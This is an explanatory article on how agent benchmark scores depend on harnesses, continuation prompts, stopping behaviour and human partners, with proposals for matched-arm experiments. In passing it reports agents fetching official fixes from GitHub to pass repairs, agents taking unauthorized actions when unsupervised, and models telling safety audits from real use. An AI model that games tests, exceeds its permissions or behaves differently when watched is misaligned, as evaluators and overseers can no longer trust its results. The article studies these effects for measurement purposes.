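On AutoLab, the curve rose at 79.7 points per full budget in an early period and 9.1 in a late one. Between the two periods, the share of runs still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44, and those runs' rate of progress fell from 98.3 to 20.5. On a logarithmic scale, about 28% of the slowdown came from runs ending and the rest from slower progress in the runs that continued. A reader who saw only the curve might have attributed the whole slowdown to agents running out of ideas. EdgeBench avoids this ambiguity by not letting agents stop.

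Model rankings can also reverse depending on whether gains are divided by the declared budget or by the time the agent actually worked. The table shows each model's gain after the first 5% of the budget, calculated both ways.

| Model | Median budget used | Gain per declared budget (rank) | Gain per working time (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
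| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last by declared budget but first and second by working time. The working-time comparison favors them somewhat, because progress is usually fastest near the start and they stopped before the slower later hours. The team therefore compared all models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when at least 77% of each model's runs were still going. Gemini was still first, and GPT-5.5 was third.

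Which ranking is more useful depends on how the agent will be run. Someone who leaves an agent unattended overnight cares about what it has achieved by morning, so it matters if the agent stops early. If a harness restarts the agent when it stops, the remaining time can still be used. With restarts, Claude Opus 4.7's 9.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 became a 3.4-point deficit, although that deficit could be due to chance.

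In their original test of 17 models, Xu and colleagues found that persistence predicted the score better than the quality of the first attempt did. But getting a model to persist does not always raise its score. They changed the prompt of another harness, mini-swe-agent, to tell agents "DO NOT submit at first pass" and to keep optimizing. Compared with the standard harness, MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 points on a 0-to-1 scale, while GPT-5.4, which had often stopped early, lost 0.03. The harnesses also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

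The Meituan team recommends reporting the score along with the share of the budget used, the gain per unit of working time, and whether the harness lets an agent stop.

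## What the score can show about intrinsic capability

The same AutoLab runs put Gemini 3.1 Pro near the bottom of the ranking or at the top, depending on how the evaluator counted time, so it helps to keep three things apart:

- what a model can do under some harness
- what it does under this harness
- how long it chooses to work

A benchmark score measures what the model does under one harness, and the time it chooses to work is one of the causes of that score. Intrinsic capability means what a model could do by itself. Taken literally, this would be close to nothing on most agent tasks, because a language model without a harness can't even open a file. The nearest usable idea is the best the model could do under any fair harness. If S(m, h) is the success rate of model m in harness h, and H is the set of harnesses that count as fair, then

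C(m) = the largest S(m, h) for any h in H.

H must exclude some harnesses, because a harness with the solutions stored inside it would give every model a perfect score. A reasonable rule is to allow general tools and exclude knowledge of the particular task. People will disagree about cases in between, such as a message telling the model that its answer is wrong. Nobody can measure C(m) directly, since that would mean trying every harness in H.

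### The argument from an unattended run

The case for treating the score as intrinsic capability anyway goes roughly like this:

1. No person helped during the run.
2. The fixed prompt added no information about the task.
3. Every model got the same prompt.
4. The run ended when the model had nothing more to give.

If all four assumptions are true, the agent succeeded because of the model and failed only where the task was beyond the model. Few evaluators would defend all four, but a reader who sees a leaderboard with only model names and percentages has to make similar assumptions.

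### Help that arrives without a person

People don't take part in the run, but they built the harness, which supplies tools and memory and often keeps the model going. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) shows how much the harness can matter. Waugh tested 51 models on logic puzzles such as Sudoku, most of them in two ways. In the direct version, a model had to write the whole solution in one reply. In the iterative version, it could make moves, check the board, see which rule it had broken and start again.

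Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking (reasoning that a model writes before it answers), solved 1 of 300 puzzles (0.3%) when asked directly and 9 of 30 (30.0%) by iterating. The 300 puzzles covered 20 varieties, and the 30 covered four. Easier puzzles don't explain the gap, because the model solved none of those 30 when asked directly. The table compares results on the same puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles | Solved directly | Solved by iterating |
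|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 30 | 0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% |

Part of GPT-5.2's gain may come from fewer failed requests. More than a third of its direct requests at this setting failed without a reply, apparently because of a server time limit, and iterating splits the work into shorter requests.

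The tools didn't help every model. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 solved 1 of 300 puzzles directly, the same as Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, but it solved none of 30 by iterating. An evaluator who had only asked directly would have rated the two models equal.

The harness can matter even more for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or take turns in a chat. In an ordinary harness they often produce malformed replies. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, avoided this by presenting the run as a document for the model to continue. The document contains free-form notes, with tags around each command and its output. It opens with three steps from another model's run to show the base model how the work proceeds.

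Changing only the format of this document raised success rates on 100 software repairs, with three attempts at each. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded 4.33% of the time when the whole document was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33.00% of the time when it used notes and tags. The same change raised MiMo-V2.5's rate from 14.67% to 42.00%. Neither model received any training between the two measurements.

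The borrowed opening steps are harder to classify. They raised Qwen's success rate from 24.00% to 33.00% and MiMo's from 28.00% to 42.00%. The steps came from instruction-trained models and could point the base model to relevant files. Some of the longer openings that Qin and colleagues tried included parts of the correct fix. Three steps may be a fair demonstration of how to work, but they are evidently close to the boundary of H.

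A defender of the score can reply that these are extreme cases, because a single reply without tools is a poor harness for a long puzzle, and so is a format that the model can hardly write. The choice among good harnesses seems to matter much less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software repairs, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%.

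Other comparisons also found larger differences between models than between harnesses. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range across models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organize scattered information, harnesses raised or lowered scores by at most 0.7 points on average, while model averages spanned 27.2 points.

This is good evidence that a score from a mature, well-connected harness mostly reflects the model. But a poor connection to the benchmark can lower the score substantially. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Scores can also differ between established harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness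 and 55.4% in Claude Code.

### A prompt that carries a verdict

In Pencil Puzzle Bench, when a model wrote ordinary text before solving the puzzle, the harness replied, "Not done yet, keep going!! Puzzle isn't complete." The harness checked the board first, so the message was always true. A model therefore couldn't fail by handing in a wrong solution. Its run ended only when it solved the puzzle, gave up, reached the 5,000-move limit or crashed.

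The prompt told the agent nothing it couldn't have found out for itself, because a tool for checking the board was available at every step and would have returned the same verdict. This is the best defense of the score, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would have checked. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has little reason to check again, and in those cases the harness caught the mistake.

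Qin and colleagues' harness gives a smaller hint. If a base model tries to submit before changing any source file, the harness rejects the submission once, with a message that at least one file needs editing. That is true of every task in the benchmark, so the message hardly helps the model find the fault, but it does rule out the possibility that nothing is wrong.

If a harness uses continuation prompts, the score best reflects the agent's intrinsic capability when the prompt is neutral and sent every time the agent stops. Such a prompt doesn't tell the agent whether its work is correct, though it still gives the agent another turn.

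### Same prompt, different models

The same prompting rule can help one model more than another. Liu and Han found an example in how harnesses treat replies that hit the output limit. Qwen3.8-27B hit the limit in 52 trials with Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue. OpenCode, another of the three harnesses, had no such prompt, and 33 of the 34 trials that ended at the limit failed. OpenCode's overall score with this model was 8 to 9 points below those of the other two harnesses.

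With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, which fits this explanation but could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the order of the harnesses changed, and OpenCode beat the simplest of the three by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. A rule that lowers one model's score by several points may not lower another's at all, so ranking models in OpenCode alone would have put Qwen at a disadvantage.

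*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and found that weaker models depended more on the harness on one measure of success, but not in the share of tasks that earned full credit. An evaluator could allow for the harness's effect if it were consistently larger for weaker models.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far a ranking can be trusted beyond the conditions that produced it. Their measure runs from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 when the ranking would probably survive a change of tasks and harnesses. In simplified notation,

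R = V / (V + T/t + A/a + E/(t × a)).

Here V is the variation between models that persists across conditions. T is the variation from some models doing better on particular tasks, and A is the variation from some doing better in particular harnesses. E is all remaining variation, t is the number of tasks, and a is the number of harnesses.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain t. With unlimited tasks, R can rise no higher than

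V / (V + A/a).

If A is as large as V, R cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks the benchmark has, but it could reach 0.8 with four.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of rankings across the benchmarks they studied. For complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, the reliability was 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, it was only 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097.

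These estimates look much more pessimistic than Liu and Han's results, perhaps partly because each of the nine benchmarks in the leaderboard data had only two or three harnesses, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about how the models would do in others. Large differences between models also tend to persist across harnesses. Qin and colleagues ranked six base models on the same repairs in two harnesses, and the rankings had a correlation of about 0.89. A gap of 25 points in one harness is therefore decent evidence about the models themselves, while a gap of three points is mostly evidence about the two particular systems the evaluator ran.

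### Reasons for stopping

The claim with the least evidence is that a run ended because the model had reached the limit of its capability. Agents stop to wait for instructions, and in the security tasks about half of the continued runs improved after the first stop.

Runs also end for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment. Of the 30 iterative runs behind Opus 4.6's score of 30.0%, nine solved the puzzle, one failed, and 20 ended in infrastructure errors such as timeouts. If those 20 had all succeeded, the score would have been 97%. Leaving them out would give 90%, but that figure is no more reliable, because runs on harder puzzles take longer and probably time out more often.

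Qin and colleagues' comparison of base models with their further-trained versions suggests that an agent's score depends heavily on whether it finishes its work. The base version of MiMo-V2.5 explicitly submitted its work in 27% of runs and produced no code change in 35%. After further training, it submitted in 89% of runs and produced no code change in 2%, while its success rate rose from 37.7% to 74.0%. The two versions ran in different harnesses, and training improved other skills too, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from finishing more reliably. But the base model clearly didn't fail only because it misunderstood the code.

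An evaluator could answer the objection by telling the agent to continue each time it tries to stop, until it no longer improves. This makes the premise more plausible, but only for that conversation. Agents that had stalled on the security tasks made further progress when restarted from a summary, so a model may be capable of more than it achieved in a run that stopped improving.

### Reading the score as a lower bound

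A defender of the score can concede most of this and still keep something useful. On this reading, a verified success proves that the model can do the task under that setup, while a failure doesn't prove that it can't. For any fair harness h,

C(m) ≥ S(m, h).

Bad tools, awkward formats and early stops can only make a score too low, so they matter little when the score is used to show that a model can do something. Opus 4.6's iterative score shows that the model could solve some of these puzzles when it had a way to check the board, which its score of 0.3% had not ruled out.

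Sampling error alone can make the score too high, which makes the lower bound less secure. Nine successes in 30 attempts give a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. The cautious lower bound is therefore about 17%, and it applies only to puzzles like the ones Waugh used.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when the evaluator counts a task as solved after one success in several attempts. In one harness, the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B repaired 7.4% of programs per run on average and 24.2% at least once in eight runs, but it repaired none in all eight. A working repair is hard to produce by accident, so the 24.2% is reasonable evidence of what the model can occasionally do. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts with probability

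1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 0.90.

A success may also come from a leaked answer. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials had fetched the official fix from GitHub. They then cut the agents off from the network, but this doesn't help if the model memorized the fix during training. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 base-model runs and found only 17 in which the model seemed to be looking for the solution, perhaps because base models haven't yet learned to do so.

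Retries with feedback from the scorer raise the score in a different way. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 long programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% on average and solved 25.0% at least once in three independent attempts. When it received the test results between attempts, it reached 55.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the feedback rather than from having more attempts. The 55.0% shows that the model can make good use of test results, but it is not a lower bound on what the model can do without them.

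The verifier also has to be correct. If its tests miss a serious bug, a run that passes them may still be a failure.

An evaluator can't rank two models from lower bounds alone, even if the bounds are sound. Suppose one model can do at least 40% of a set of tasks and another can do at least 30%. The second may still be more capable if its harness suited it badly. To compare them, the evaluator also needs some reason to think that neither model's score is far below what it could achieve.

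### What is lost without people

Many tasks that a model fails alone become easier when it can ask a question or have its work corrected. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 397 tasks in areas such as coding, research and customer service, both alone and with a partner who could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve actions. The partner was GPT-4.1 playing a person, so the results have the usual weaknesses of simulated users.

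Averaged over five models, the partner raised the success rate by 8.4 points, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13.3% alone to 66.7% with a partner on the research tasks and from 39.1% to 52.2% on the coding tasks, but fell from 16.1% to 9.7% on the airline service tasks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. These are older models, and each attempted every task once per condition.

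The coding and research results are the most relevant to capability, because those tasks start by giving the agent the information it needs. In customer service, the customer often holds a necessary fact, so a failure without a partner is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

Having a partner available was not enough if the agent didn't consult them. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a research proposal in 87% of its tasks with a partner but passed none of them. It also used its partner less than any other model did in any area. Wu and colleagues call this premature self-completion. A continuation prompt that bans questions would focus an evaluator on the opposite skill, working alone.

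On 35 tasks with actions that required a person's permission, the share of runs without an unauthorized action was an average of 26.9 percentage points higher when a partner was present. If an unattended evaluation responds to every pause with an instruction to proceed, it can't measure whether the agent would have waited for permission.

People can also contribute knowledge. Feng and colleagues had experts write plans, without any code, for the 20 programming tasks. With a plan, Opus 4.6 passed 58.3%, slightly more than when it received test results between attempts. With both a plan and live guidance, it passed 61.7%. So a model that failed five out of six tasks on its own could do most of the tasks once someone had worked out the approach.

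An automated evaluation also lacks human judgment of whether the work is any good. In August 2025, METR asked an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to complete 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent ran in Inspect's standard loop and never saw the tests. Its work passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average. Common problems were missing tests and poor documentation, and one of the four also had a fault in its core function.

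METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) followed this up with real maintainers. Four of them reviewed 296 code changes by five models without knowing who or what had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

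METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do. Human developers usually get feedback and revise their work, but these agents had one attempt without feedback. The score can therefore exaggerate how useful the unattended work is and understate what the models could do with a reviewer.

An unattended run may also look unlike real use to the model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. In coding scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 9% of the time. Running the audit inside a real coding harness raised this to 21%. For Opus 4.8, the same change raised it only from 2% to 3%.

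These audits test how models behave rather than how capable they are, and the study did not examine continuation prompts. But when a user sends the same sentence six times in a row, it is an obvious sign that no person is replying. A model that notices this might work differently, for example by guessing instead of asking. It is an open question whether this changes capability scores, and in which direction.

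### Matched arms for a narrower claim

An evaluator can support a claim such as "in this harness, with this budget, the model completes 42% of these tasks when it decides when to stop, and a neutral prompt adds seven points" (the numbers are invented). To test such a claim, the evaluator would run the same model on the same tasks in three arms, with identical tools, starting files and budgets.

| Arm | What happens when the agent stops | What the arm measures |
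|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The run ends | What the agent does when the decision is its own |
| Neutral prompt | The harness asks it to continue if work remains or submit if not | What another turn and a plain instruction add |
| Refused stops | The harness sends the agent back to work until the budget is gone | What the agent does with the whole budget |

In the neutral arm, the continuation prompt has to follow every ordinary stop, up to a fixed cap, without any check of the work. A submission ends the run. In all three arms, the scorer's results stay hidden until the run is over.

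The harness should also save a copy of the work at every stop. Copies from the first stop in the neutral arm should score about the same as finished runs in the arm without prompts. If the scores differ by more than chance can explain, something in the instructions probably changed the agent's behavior before any prompt arrived. In the arm with refused stops, the copies show whether extra work improved a solution or ruined it.

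To find out which stops benefit from a prompt, an evaluator could borrow a method from Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*. They randomly chose at each eligible point in a run whether to intervene, for example by reviewing an action before the agent carried it out. Applied to stops, the harness would toss a coin between the neutral prompt and a message that merely gives the agent another turn. The effect at stops with history x is then

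b(x) = average final score with the prompt − average final score with the bare message.

With enough runs, the evaluator could compare stops where the agent asks a question with stops where it claims to have finished. Sawarni and colleagues did not test continuation prompts, but the method requires only a record of what the agent and the harness did.

Each arm needs several runs per task, and the calculation should treat the task as the unit. For task i, let dᵢ be the average result with the prompt minus the average result without it. The estimated effect is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is

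SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 12. Five runs of the same task are not five independent tasks, so counting them as 500 separate results would usually make the interval too narrow.

Small benchmarks often miss a real effect. Liu and Han calculated that an evaluator using 45 software repairs would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 repairs, an evaluator would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

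Anyone who wants to generalize to the models themselves also needs more than one harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a way to report the result. Every model runs in every harness several times, and the evaluator divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the way the two combine, and chance. The harness's share is

(variation due to the harness + variation due to the combination) / total variation.

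The three arms can replace the harnesses in this formula. A large share would mean that the stopping rule strongly affects scores, either for every model or for some more than others.

Finally, the evaluator should report why each model's runs ended in each arm. If crashes remain after a rerun, the evaluator should give the score as a range, which would have been 30% to 97% for Opus 4.6 on the puzzles.
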